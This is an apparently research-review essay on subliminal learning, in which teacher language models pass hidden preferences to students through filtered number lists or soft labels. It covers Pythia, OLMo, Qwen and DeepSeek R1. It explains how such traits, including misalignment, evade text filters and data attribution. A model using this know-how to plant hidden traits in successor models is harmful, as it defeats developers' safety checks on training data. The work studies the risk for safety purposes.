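Cloud and colleagues, who announced subliminal learning in 2025, wrote that it occurs only if teacher and student share a base model. In August 2026, Hadley and Gultepe still argued that shared initialization is required. In their account, a teacher writing numbers behaves much like a random network, and only a student with nearly the same internal structure can recover the teacher's preference from the numbers. Tang and colleagues' results contradict the claim that shared initialization is always required,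 although the best student of a model's numbers is usually that same model.

### Two ways of teaching a preference

In the hard-label experiments, the student trains on numbers the teacher wrote. Base models can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave the teacher a preference for one animal by fine-tuning it on 50 unfinished sentences, such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with that animal's name. They then had it continue 100,000 lists of random numbers, filtered the continuations for format, and trained students on 10,000 of them. Control students trained on numbers from the teacher's base model, which lacks the preference. The researchers measured the preference as the probability that a student gives the animal's name as the next word in 50 new sentences. The gain is the student's probability minus its control's, so 7% for the student and 1% for the control is a gain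 of 6 percentage points.

In the soft-label experiments, the teacher writes nothing for the student. It learns its preference from about 8,000 synthetic documents in which the popularity of bears comes up in passing. In one of them, a report on an autumn festival notes that bear-shaped lanterns are a consistent favourite. The student then reads the first 64 tokens of a document from the Pile and writes up to 128 more. At each position, training moves the student's probabilities $p_S$ for the next token towards the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ by reducing

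$$\sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The quantity is zero when the two models agree completely. The control student learns from the placebo teacher described earlier, which trained on documents without animals.

A filter drops any continuation that names an animal, so the student never trains on text about bears, but it still trains on the probability the teacher gives to the word "bear" at every position. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did.

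### Counting the students that beat every control

Hard-label transfer depends heavily on training settings such as the learning rate, so Tang and colleagues trained students with 30 to 56 combinations of settings for most pairs of base models, usually with ten teachers each. If only a minority of combinations work, an average over all of them can hide the effect. They therefore counted how many students scored higher than the highest-scoring control for each pair of models and each animal.

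Some students will beat every control by luck. To find out how many, the researchers took each group of runs with the same models and settings, picked one at random to treat as the control, and counted again, repeating this 20,000 times. For Pythia models that differ in both initialization and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control, while 95% of the random reassignments gave 586 or fewer. No reassignment matched the real count in any of the conditions below.

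| Teacher's and student's base models | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
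| OLMo: different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |

The last column includes only the students that beat the controls. The 0.8 points in the fourth row is the median for the most successful fifth of the runs and does not measure the typical run.

The Pythia medians also combine four animals, in proportions that differ between rows. Dog preferences transferred best, and they account for 63% of the successful students in the second row but only 19% in the fourth. For dogs alone, the medians in those rows are 10.4 and 5.6 points, a much smaller relative gap than between the overall medians of 6.0 and 0.8. For pigs, both medians are 0.4 points.

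Averages over all runs, successful or not, better show the size of the differences. With matched settings, students with the same base model as their teacher gained 32 points more than students that shared only the teacher's initialization. Those students gained 2.2 points more than students that shared neither initialization nor data order. Most of the advantage of sharing a base model therefore disappears when the two models share only their random starting weights.

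### What a shared starting point adds

In these comparisons, "same initialization" means that two models had the same random weights before pretraining. A real successor shares much more with its predecessor, because the two separate only after some or all of pretraining. The Pythia and OLMo pairs are an extreme case of drift, because their common checkpoint comes before any training.

Even this remote common origin helped in Pythia, but it made no detectable difference in OLMo. All three groups of mismatched OLMo pairs trailed the same-model pairs by 8 to 9 points on average, and they did not differ significantly from one another. The higher share for OLMo models with a common corpus, 48% against 37%, is therefore weak evidence that a common corpus matters more than a common initialization. Madl also ran a separate test with a larger Pythia model. In all eight comparisons, a student from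 a separately pretrained base picked up at least as much as one with the teacher's own initialization.

Random starting weights could plausibly have lasting effects. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that each random initialization leaves a statistical fingerprint that survives both pretraining and continued training on other data. The fingerprints identify a model's origin, but that alone doesn't show that they help carry a preference.

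The best evidence on drift comes from an attempt to reproduce Pythia. Tang and colleagues retrained the 160-million-parameter model from the same initialization, with the same data in the same order and the same version of the training software. However, they used 8 processors instead of EleutherAI's 32, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. These small differences can accumulate over 143,000 steps. By the end of training, preferences passed between the original and the copy only about as well as between models that had trained on the data in different orders.

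They found something similar in three published Pythia models that supposedly had different initial weights. The checkpoints showed that a reset had given all three the original model's weights after the first step, but the optimizer's state still reflected the first gradient from the old weights. That small disturbance left the finished models about as far from the original as models with a different data order, and transfer among them was much weaker than within a single model. Two models can thus share an initialization and a training recipe and still end up too far apart for strong transfer. The distance between a predecessor's and a successor's weights would be more useful for predicting transfer than their common ancestry.

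Still, the student that shared the teacher's base model nearly always did best. When the researchers trained students from different base models on identical numbers from the same teachers, that student stayed ahead at every measured point in 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and all 15 OLMo comparisons. In the two exceptions, that student's preference peaked early and then faded while the other student's kept growing.

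Preferences also passed between Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and between Pythia and OLMo. Models of different sizes can't have the same initial weights, so transfer between them shows that shared initialization is unnecessary. Preferences can also pass between other model families through numbers, as well as through the prose described earlier, but much more weakly. When a Llama student was trained on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen model in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), it named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57 to 80% for a Qwen student.

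Transfer between model families is far from universal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a skill at counting letters passed from one copy of a Qwen model to another through unrelated text. A Nemotron student trained on text from the same kind of teacher scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised the Nemotron model's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

### An earlier checkpoint teaching a later one

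The checkpoint experiments come closer to the situation of a real successor. Tang and colleagues took 13 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, from step 75,000 to step 143,000, and made a teacher and a student from each. They trained every student on every teacher's numbers, which gives a 13-by-13 grid of results. Where the teacher comes from the earlier checkpoint, the student is a small-scale version of an extended-base successor. In the most distant of these pairs, the student's base model has had 68,000 more training steps than the teacher's, or about 140 billion more tokens, which is 91% of the teacher's base model's total training.

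In the grid of teacher and student checkpoints, transfer generally grew with the student's amount of pretraining when the teacher was late, and with the teacher's when the student was late. It was weak between two early checkpoints, even though the early teachers had learned their own preference almost perfectly. This pattern doesn't fit drift being the main obstacle, which would make transfer strongest when teacher and student share a checkpoint and weaker as their checkpoints get further apart.

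The researchers could describe nearly the whole grid by giving each checkpoint two numbers, one for its strength as a teacher and one for its strength as a student. For a teacher from checkpoint $t$ and a student from checkpoint $s$, the predicted gain is

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\,b_s + c\,e^{-|t-s|/L}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the teacher's factor and $b_s$ is the student's. The second term corrects for how close the two checkpoints are. Its size is $c$ when they are the same, and it shrinks as the number of steps between them grows, at a rate set by $L$.

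The product $a_t b_s$ alone accounts for 85 to 97% of the variation in 13 such grids, which cover ten versions of Pythia-160M and four animals. Adding the correction raises this to 95 to 98%. When the researchers fitted the formula to part of a grid and predicted the rest, it accounted for 90 to 97% of the variation in the predicted part. The formula worked well for three of four OLMo training runs, but less well for the fourth. Distance between checkpoints therefore has some effect, but over this range it matters much less than which checkpoint is the teacher and which is the student.

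As an invented example of what this means for successors, suppose an early checkpoint has a teacher factor of 0.8 and a student factor of 0.2, while a later one has factors of 0.9 and 0.8. Without the correction, a student from the early checkpoint gains $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ from the early teacher, while a student from the later checkpoint gains $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The early student gains only $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ from the later teacher.

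The 85,000-step checkpoint of Pythia-160M behaves much like the early checkpoint in this example. The numbers it generated produced a stronger preference in later checkpoints than in a student from the same checkpoint, which learned little from any teacher. The earlier algebra allows this because, after drift, the trait contributes $(KD)\cdot(JD)$ to the student's movement, which exceeds $|JD|^2$ if the later network's outputs respond in the same direction as the earlier network's, but more strongly.

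A developer might test the safety of a predecessor's text by training a fresh copy of the predecessor's base model on it and checking for hidden traits. This test can miss traits that the successor would pick up from the same text. It would miss them with a teacher like the one from step 85,000, because further pretraining had made the student more receptive.

The grid is still an easier case than most real continued pretraining. A Pythia checkpoint and its later versions come from a single run with one source of data. In the published software, the learning rate fell to its minimum around step 115,000 and stayed there. Developers who extend an old base model often change the data and raise the learning rate again, which could move the weights further per token than the last part of Pythia's pretraining did.

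### The same test with soft labels

Hard-label transfer was weak until late in pretraining, so the hard-label grids start at step 75,000. Soft labels made it possible to use much earlier checkpoints, and the 33 soft-label grids use checkpoints between step 2,000 and step 143,000. In some of these grids the teacher and student come from the same training run, while in others they differ in initialization, data order or corpus.

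In every grid, teachers from step 2,000 passed their preference to students from step 8,000 onwards. Late teachers had much stronger preferences but barely affected a student from step 2,000. Tang and colleagues compared neighbouring checkpoints and found that between steps 1,000 and 2,000 Pythia became able to transmit a preference, and between steps 2,000 and 4,000 it became able to acquire one. Finished Pythia models still acquired the preference of step-2,000 teachers, even though nearly 99% of their pretraining came after that step.

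In another grid, with nine checkpoints of Pythia-160M, the step-4,000 teacher raised the probability of "bear" in later checkpoints by about 21 points on average. Later teachers raised it by about 14 points in the step-4,000 student. The pattern reversed for the finished model, which gained about 15 points from earlier teachers but raised the probability in earlier checkpoints by about 25 points when it was the teacher.

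Having a teacher and student made from the same model brought no consistent advantage in the soft-label tests. The tests covered all 100 teacher-student pairings of ten Pythia-160M models for two animals, plus a smaller set of pairings for four more animals. Every student developed a stronger preference than its control, and students whose teacher was made from their own model did no better overall than the others. Transfer also occurred in 26 of 30 pairings between models of different sizes or families, with students of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In 13 of the 30, the student gained more from the other model's teacher than from a teacher made from its own base model.

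But some of this transfer may not be very hidden. The fine-tuned teacher places words related to bears among its ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as the untuned model does, so the student could just be learning that "bear" is now a likely word. To test this, the researchers trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, then repeated the training with 43 animal-name tokens removed from the calculation. This cut transfer sharply. A student with the same base model as its teacher still acquired some of the preference, but when Pythia-160M taught Pythia-410M, almost none of it transferred.

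That result covers only one pairing of different models and one animal, but it weakens the case that patterns in unrelated tokens carry soft-label preferences from one model to another. The hard-label experiments avoid this problem because the students were trained only on numbers, and transfer in those experiments was clearly stronger when teacher and student were the same model. Soft-label transfer is still a practical risk because a developer who searches only the training text for mentions of bears would miss it.

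### Small base models and released assistants

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after very long training, up to 20 passes over the same 10,000 number sequences, which damages the student. In one set of 20-pass runs, some of which updated all of the student's weights, students that showed strong transfer also got worse at predicting ordinary text, with error rising by roughly 1 to 4 nats. An increase of 1 nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. No developer would release a model with that much damage. The damage doesn't explain the transfer, because the control students also got worse but didn't acquire the preference. The effect was also detectable after much shorter training. But the large gains are a poor estimate of what would happen in a normal training run. In OLMo, where the training barely affected language ability, the median gains between different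 models were only 2 to 3.4 points.

The signal in Pythia's numbers may also be simpler than that in a modern assistant's text. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's continuations, then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removes any pattern in their order. Students with the teacher's base model acquired 40 to 92% as much of the preference from these sequences as from the teacher's original numbers in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% as much in OLMo. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's numbers across its responses, transfer fell sharply even though every number was still in the data. A preference carried by simple frequencies might survive drift better than one that depends on longer patterns, so the Pythia results may overstate how well transfer survives in larger models.

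These experiments test only preferences for an animal, a tree or a colour, and most of the detailed tests use a model with 160 million parameters. Each teacher differs from its base model only by the implanted preference, while a real predecessor and successor each go through full, separate post-training.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) has some indirect evidence on that last difference. It compares two post-trained versions of a newer 7-billion-parameter OLMo model: Instruct, an ordinary assistant, and Think, which reasons at length before it answers. For each of ten traits, the paper extracts the change the trait causes in one version's internal activity and adds it to the other version. If the two versions represent the trait in compatible ways, the second version should then find text written under the trait's influence easier to predict.

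Each version's trait direction transferred to the other version. With number sequences, the benefit was smaller than with a version's own trait direction but still positive, whereas the paper found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo. No student in this comparison trained on the other version's numbers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of a preference would pass between versions. It does suggest that two assistants from one family can go through different post-training and still partly share the internal structure on which hidden transfer depends.

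## Qwen and Gemma: whether the effect depends on the fine-tuning method

Hidden transfer may depend on how the developer trains the successor, even when the successor shares the necessary structure with its predecessor. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights frozen. Of three typical studies from September 2026, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) use LoRA of rank 8, and *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) uses rank 32. Nearly all of the Pythia and OLMo students trained with LoRA too. A developer may instead update all of a successor's weights, so if hidden transfer is a by-product of LoRA, these experiments are a poor guide to real successors. The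 transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 doesn't show whether LoRA is required, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service changes a model.

### Why a low rank might matter

A language model contains many weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector into an output vector. LoRA replaces a matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Training changes only $A$, which has $r$ rows, and $B$, which has $r$ columns. Here $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the change. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000, or 0.4% as many.

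For an input $x$, fine-tuning changes the output by $\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$, which is a weighted sum of the $r$ columns of $B$. At rank 1, $B$ has only one column, so every input, whether a request for numbers or a question about animals, shifts the output along the same line by an amount that depends on the input.

A teacher's love of wolves might slightly shift its choice of digits in thousands of contexts. If training can change all the student's weights freely, the student can learn those shifts one by one. If training can change the weights in only a few directions, a single change that produces many of the shifts at once, such as a love of wolves, is more useful. This is only a hypothesis, but a finding in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) supports it. At ranks below 64, the strongest single direction in the trained matrix $BA$ was enough to reproduce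 most of the preference.

### An inverted U

Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 4-billion-parameter model from Google's open Gemma 3 family. A system prompt assigned the teacher a favourite animal, and each student trained on 10,000 number sequences. The table gives the percentage of Qwen's answers that contained the animal's name.

| LoRA rank | Wolf | Cat | Owl | Eagle |
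|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.9 | 9.5 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 16.6 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 39.0 | 10.9 | 22.8 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 12.3 | 16.1 | 21.1 |
| 64 | 46.3 | 10.6 | 21.4 | 35.3 |
| 128 | 37.1 | 1.4 | 13.5 | 71.9 |
| 512 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 |

Transfer rises with rank and then falls, and it disappears when training updates all the weights. The rank that gives the most transfer differs between animals, so testing only rank 8 would show a strong effect for cats but little of the effect for eagles. Gemma also acquired preferences, but Llama 3.1 acquired almost none of the three that Nief and colleagues tested.

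The decline at high ranks may be due more to the learning rate than to rank itself. Nief and colleagues set $\alpha = r$, so the factor in front of $BA$ is 1 at every rank, and they list a single learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$. At a higher rank, more trained columns add up, so the same learning rate can change the model more per step. If they also used this learning rate for full fine-tuning, it was 20 times the full fine-tuning rate in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, tuned the learning rate and the amount of data, and found transfer at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning.

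### The same words in training and testing

Qwen's default system prompt gives its name and maker and calls it a helpful assistant. The table's figures come from students that had this prompt in both training and testing. When Nief and colleagues left the prompt empty for the test, the rank-32 student named wolves in 12.9% of answers instead of 50.4%. The 12.9% may be how often Qwen names wolves without its usual prompt, rather than a remnant of the trait. With an empty test prompt, the figure stays between 10.7 and 13.1% at every rank from 2 to 256, including ranks at which students tested with the default prompt showed no transfer.

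Other prompts had large and unpredictable effects. A prompt that called the model ChatGPT raised wolf answers to 97.9% at rank 8, but the same student named wolves in only 0.9% of answers with the default Qwen prompt. For cats, the ChatGPT prompt produced no transfer at any rank.

To locate the effect, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual words. Leaving it on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt preserved most of the preference, and switching it off only there removed most of the preference. The student had apparently learned to produce the teacher's bias whenever that word appeared.

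A successor trains on many different prompts, so it may have no single word to play this role. But a chat model's input also contains fixed markers that show where each turn begins. When students trained with an empty system prompt, some transfer remained (19.9% for wolves at rank 8), concentrated at these markers. The markers appear in nearly all of an assistant's conversations, both in post-training and in use, so context dependence doesn't rule out transfer to a real successor. It makes transfer easier to miss, though, because a developer who tests with a different prompt from the one in the training data may see nothing. Chat markers aren't always necessary for transfer, since the Pythia students had none.

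### Transfer as a learned steering vector

The steering-vector paper offers an explanation of what the student learns. As a language model processes text, each layer reads a running vector of activations and adds to it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to these activations to change the model's behaviour. To extract the teacher's, the paper runs the model on number prompts $x$ with the trait prompt and again with a neutral one, and averages the difference in activations $h$:

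$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \operatorname{mean}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big].$$

The student's vector is the average difference between the trained student and the original model when both are given the neutral prompt. During training, the student's vector turned towards the teacher's, while a control student's vector stayed almost unrelated to the teacher's.

The paper also reports experiments that removed or added these vectors. Removing $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers prevented almost all transfer of the preference, even though the teacher still had its cat-loving prompt. Students acquired the preference when the teacher had only the added vector and no prompt. Removing the learned direction from a trained student eliminated more than half of the trait. The vector therefore accounts for much of the effect,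 though not all of it.

This gives a way to predict which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, the paper added each teacher vector to an untrained Qwen model and counted how often the model named the animal. These rates had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the rates in students trained on the numbers. Steering could not induce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Steering did induce a preference for peacocks, which transferred after ten passes over the data but not after two.

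The prediction works less well for comparing teachers that have the same trait. Tang and colleagues found that, among 102 dog-loving Pythia teachers, the strength of the teachers' own preferences explained 73.8% of the variation in the ranking of their students. Adding the effect of steering raised this by only 0.3 percentage points. Steering may show whether a model represents a trait in a form that can transfer, but for comparing versions of one teacher, asking the teacher about its preferences takes less work and is about as informative.

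Different model families represent a trait along different directions, which would explain why transfer between them often fails. The steering-vector paper trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers and vice versa.

| Trait | Qwen before training | Qwen after OLMo's numbers | OLMo before training | OLMo after Qwen's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
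| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

For comparison, Qwen students of a cat-loving Qwen teacher reached 67.7%. The table compares students with the untrained model rather than with a control student, so some of the declines may be a side effect of training on any numbers, and they could hide a small positive transfer. The results rule out transfer close to as large as that within Qwen, but not the gains of a few points that Tang and colleagues found between small models from different families.

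The account also does not cover every kind of network. Adding a steering vector amounts to changing a network's biases, the constants that each layer adds. In the paper's handwritten-digit experiment, training only a student's biases left accuracy near chance, whereas training all the weights worked.

### When full fine-tuning does transfer a trait

The digit experiments already show that hidden transfer in general does not need LoRA. For language models, the results are mixed.

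| Experiment | Source of the teacher's trait | Optimizer | Transfer when all weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues, Qwen | System prompt | AdamW | None |
| Steering-vector paper, Qwen, Llama and OLMo | System prompt | Adaptive, such as Adam | None |
| Steering-vector paper, Qwen | Strong steering vector | AdamW | Yes, weaker than with LoRA |
| Tang and colleagues, Pythia | Fine-tuning | AdamW | None at eight learning rates |
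| Tang and colleagues, Pythia | Fine-tuning | Plain gradient descent | Yes, weaker than with LoRA |

Only the two Pythia rows isolate a single difference. Tang and colleagues trained students of one dog-loving teacher and one lion-loving teacher, making 20 passes over the same 10,000 sequences. With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning transferred both preferences, the lion preference especially weakly. With AdamW, it transferred neither. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, AdamW damaged the student's general language ability at least as much as plain gradient descent did at its best rate, so the failure was not due to AdamW changing the model too little.

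The optimizer may matter because AdamW rescales each weight's step, which could obscure a weak signal when millions of weights are trainable. But this doesn't always happen, because student models in the digit experiments still learned from their teachers when trained with Adam.

Papers disagree about whether LoRA fine-tuning with plain gradient descent produces transfer. The steering-vector paper found none and attributed this to a few parameters whose very large gradients dominate the update. Nief and colleagues and Tang and colleagues found transfer after raising the learning rate. In Pythia, the best learning rate for plain gradient descent was several hundred times the best rate for AdamW.

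The way the teacher was given its bias could explain other differences. A strong steering vector shifts the teacher's output in much the same way in every context, which gives the student a more consistent signal than a system prompt does. According to Tang and colleagues, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) also found transfer under full fine-tuning with Adam when a steering vector produced the teacher's bias. The model may matter too, because the simple number frequencies that carry much of Pythia's preference may be easier to learn than longer patterns.

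The amount of data is the difference most relevant to developers. Feng found no transfer under full fine-tuning with 10,000 examples at any learning rate he tried, but did find it with far more data. A null result with 10,000 examples, the usual number in these experiments, therefore can't show that a successor would be safe after training on millions. The transfer Feng found with more data also makes "LoRA artifact" too strong a description, because LoRA seems to make hidden transfer easier to produce with little data but is not required for it.

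### What this implies for post-training on varied data

Other training data dilutes the predecessor's signal. On the linear calculation given earlier, if 5% of each batch comes from the predecessor, each step pushes the successor toward the trait about a twentieth as much as it would if the whole batch did. Over a long run those pushes could still add up, because their total depends on how much of the predecessor's text the successor trains on, not on its share of the mix. Mixing in other data would offer real protection only if that data counteracted the trait or changed the weights enough to weaken the signal.

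The form of the data also matters. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer to Llama 3.1 from lists of numbers, but the steering-vector paper transferred a preference for tigers to the same model using paraphrased instructions and answers, again with LoRA. Such text is much closer to post-training data than lists of numbers are. Developers also can't easily identify the examples that cause the transfer. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* tested methods that estimate how much each token contributes to the effect. The methods usually found the most influential tokens, but the tokens they ranked lowest sometimes transmitted as much of the preference as a random selection.

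Transfer was also weaker when the teacher's trait came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. In the steering-vector paper, students of a teacher fine-tuned to love cats named cats in 19.2% of answers after nine passes over the data, compared with 67.7% for students of a prompted teacher. Both figures come from LoRA students trained only on numbers the teacher generated, so neither is an estimate of how strongly a successor would pick up a trait.

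For harmful traits, the method of supervision matters too. Askin and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, study misalignment with a method in which the student writes the text. As Tang and colleagues describe it, the student receives a reward for each token it writes, equal to

$$\log p_T - \log p_S,$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for that token. If the teacher gives a token a 20% chance and the student gives it 10%, the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Averaged over many samples, this trains the student towards the same goal as the soft-label Pythia experiments, but with more noise, because each step uses only the token that the student happened to write. As in those experiments, filtering the text would not remove the trait from the teacher's scores.

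The full fine-tuning experiments above make transfer plausible when a broad post-training mixture includes a predecessor's text, especially in large amounts. But none of them used such a mixture, so we can't estimate from them how much transfer would occur.

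## DeepSeek V3, R1 and V3.1: a documented family on one base model

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, has described in unusual detail which models wrote its post-training data. Several of its main releases from December 2024 to the end of 2025 derive from one base model, V3-Base. These releases show how a developer combines reused weights with synthetic data. But DeepSeek's published benchmark scores measure skills, so they can't show whether hidden traits also passed from model to model.

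### The family tree

DeepSeek trained V3-Base from scratch rather than from an earlier model's weights. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek states that it initialized all the parameters randomly and pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Two more phases increased the length of text the model can process from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 128,000. Each phase took 1,000 steps of about 63 million tokens, for a total of roughly 126 billion tokens.

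In the table, "not established" means that the fact is unconfirmed, not that DeepSeek has kept it secret.

| Model | Starting weights | Added training | Models named as sources of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Random | 14.8 trillion tokens, then about 126 billion | None used deliberately |
| V3 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on 1.5 million samples, then reinforcement learning | An internal R1 model (indirectly), V2.5 |
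| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Reinforcement learning only | Only its own responses |
| R1 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on 804,745 samples, then reinforcement learning | An earlier R1 checkpoint, V3, V2.5 (through reused data) |
| V3-0324 | Not established | Reinforcement learning; the rest not established | Not established |
| R1-0528 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| V3.1 | V3's original base checkpoint | 839 billion tokens, then post-training | None named |
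| V3.1-Terminus | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| V3.2 | A base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus | 943.7 billion tokens, then post-training | Models fine-tuned from V3.2's own base |

The entries for the updates are the least certain. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists V3-0324, released in March 2025, and R1-0528, released in May 2025, among six models with the V3 architecture, and describes R1-0528 as an update of R1. V3-Base is the most likely starting point for both, but models with the same architecture don't necessarily share any weights. Either update could also have started from the finished V3 or R1. DeepSeek mentions in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its reinforcement learning has used a certain stabilizing technique since V3-0324, so that update evidently had some reinforcement learning of its own.

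DeepSeek calls V3.1-Terminus the last version of V3.1, which suggests that the two have the same base model. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus Overview* (2025) describes Terminus as "an updated checkpoint of the DeepSeek-V3 family" and lists the collection of its training data as undisclosed. NVIDIA hosts the model but did not train it, so the overview is weak evidence about what DeepSeek has published.

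### What an internal R1 model contributed to V3

DeepSeek used the name R1 for at least two models. Some of the training data for V3, released in December 2024, came from an internal R1 model. The R1 that DeepSeek released a month later must have been a different model, because its training used output from the finished V3.

The internal R1 wrote answers to mathematics problems, programming competition questions and logic puzzles. The answers were accurate, but DeepSeek found them overthought, badly formatted and too long. It therefore trained an expert model for each subject, rather than fine-tuning V3 directly on R1's answers. The expert's training data included two versions of every problem, one with an ordinary answer and one with R1's answer and a system prompt with instructions to reflect and verify. DeepSeek then used several hundred steps of reinforcement learning to train the expert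 to combine the two styles without the system prompt.

The expert models generated the reasoning data for V3. DeepSeek used rejection sampling, generating several answers and keeping only the good ones, then fine-tuned V3-Base on the result for two passes. The internal R1 thus influenced V3 through the expert models. For other tasks, such as creative writing and simple questions, an older model, V2.5, generated the answers and human annotators checked them. The full set contained 1.5 million samples, but DeepSeek doesn't say how many were reasoning data.

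A test on V2.5 shows that this process passed on R1's long answers along with its reasoning skill. DeepSeek fine-tuned one copy of V2.5 on short reasoning and another on data from the experts. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the copy trained on expert data scored 83.2%, compared with 74.6% for the other, but its answers averaged 1,510 tokens rather than 769. DeepSeek intended the experts to keep R1's accuracy without its excessive length, and they only partly succeeded. V2.5 could learn to write longer answers from the visible length of the training examples, so no hidden pattern is needed to explain the change.

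In its account of this post-training, DeepSeek doesn't identify the starting weights of the internal R1 or the experts, so the type of shared initialization is unknown for this link. The final student and the original teacher had the same starting weights if the internal R1 came from V3-Base, but no common checkpoint if it came from V2.5 or another older model.

### How V3-Base became R1

The route from V3-Base to the released R1 is much better documented. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek describes these steps:

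1. It trained V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and the required format. The result was R1-Zero, whose accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.
2. R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems. DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones, had V3 rewrite them in a clearer style and a consistent language, and used human annotators to check the rewritten text.
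3. DeepSeek fine-tuned a fresh copy of V3-Base on this small set and gave it reinforcement learning, which produced an intermediate checkpoint.
4. The intermediate checkpoint wrote several answers to each of a large collection of problems. DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. Where fixed rules could not check an answer, V3 compared it with a reference answer.
5. DeepSeek added about 200,000 other samples. Many came from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. For some tasks, V3 also wrote a chain of thought to precede the answer.
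6. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base again, for two to three passes over the combined set, and finished with 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning.

In step 6, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base instead of continuing from the intermediate checkpoint. The training settings at the end of the report name V3-Base as the starting model for both rounds of fine-tuning, though the main description of the pipeline is easy to misread on this point. An independent reconstruction in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also starts the second round from V3-Base. R1 is therefore a same-base successor of the intermediate checkpoint.

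The exact size of the fine-tuning set was 804,745 samples:

| Subject | Samples | Average tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The four technical subjects add up to 626,933 samples, not 600,000, probably because DeepSeek counted some software engineering samples as code in the table but as non-reasoning data in the text. Multiplying samples by average length gives about 4.3 billion tokens, of which the general samples make up 6%. Most of the text in R1's fine-tuning set therefore came from the intermediate checkpoint, even though several models contributed.

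### How closely R1 meets the theorem's conditions

DeepSeek fine-tuned both the intermediate checkpoint and R1 from V3-Base, so teacher and student started from identical weights. The same is true of V3 as a teacher of R1, and of R1-Zero as a teacher of the intermediate checkpoint. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, a released model, mainly on the output of a model with the same starting weights, which is the condition under which subliminal learning works best.

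The amount of data also makes hidden transfer more plausible. R1's fine-tuning set had 800,000 samples, compared with 10,000 in most subliminal learning experiments, and many of the samples were far longer. Feng found transfer under full fine-tuning with amounts of data closer to R1's, though DeepSeek's samples were correct worked solutions instead of numbers. That difference makes transfer less plausible, as does the last round of reinforcement learning, which could have weakened or removed an inherited trait.

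Visible content clearly did transfer. After the second round of fine-tuning but before the final reinforcement learning, the new model scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 74.0% for the intermediate checkpoint. It gained nearly all of this ability from written solutions. This is ordinary learning from worked examples, and it would also work for a student with different starting weights.

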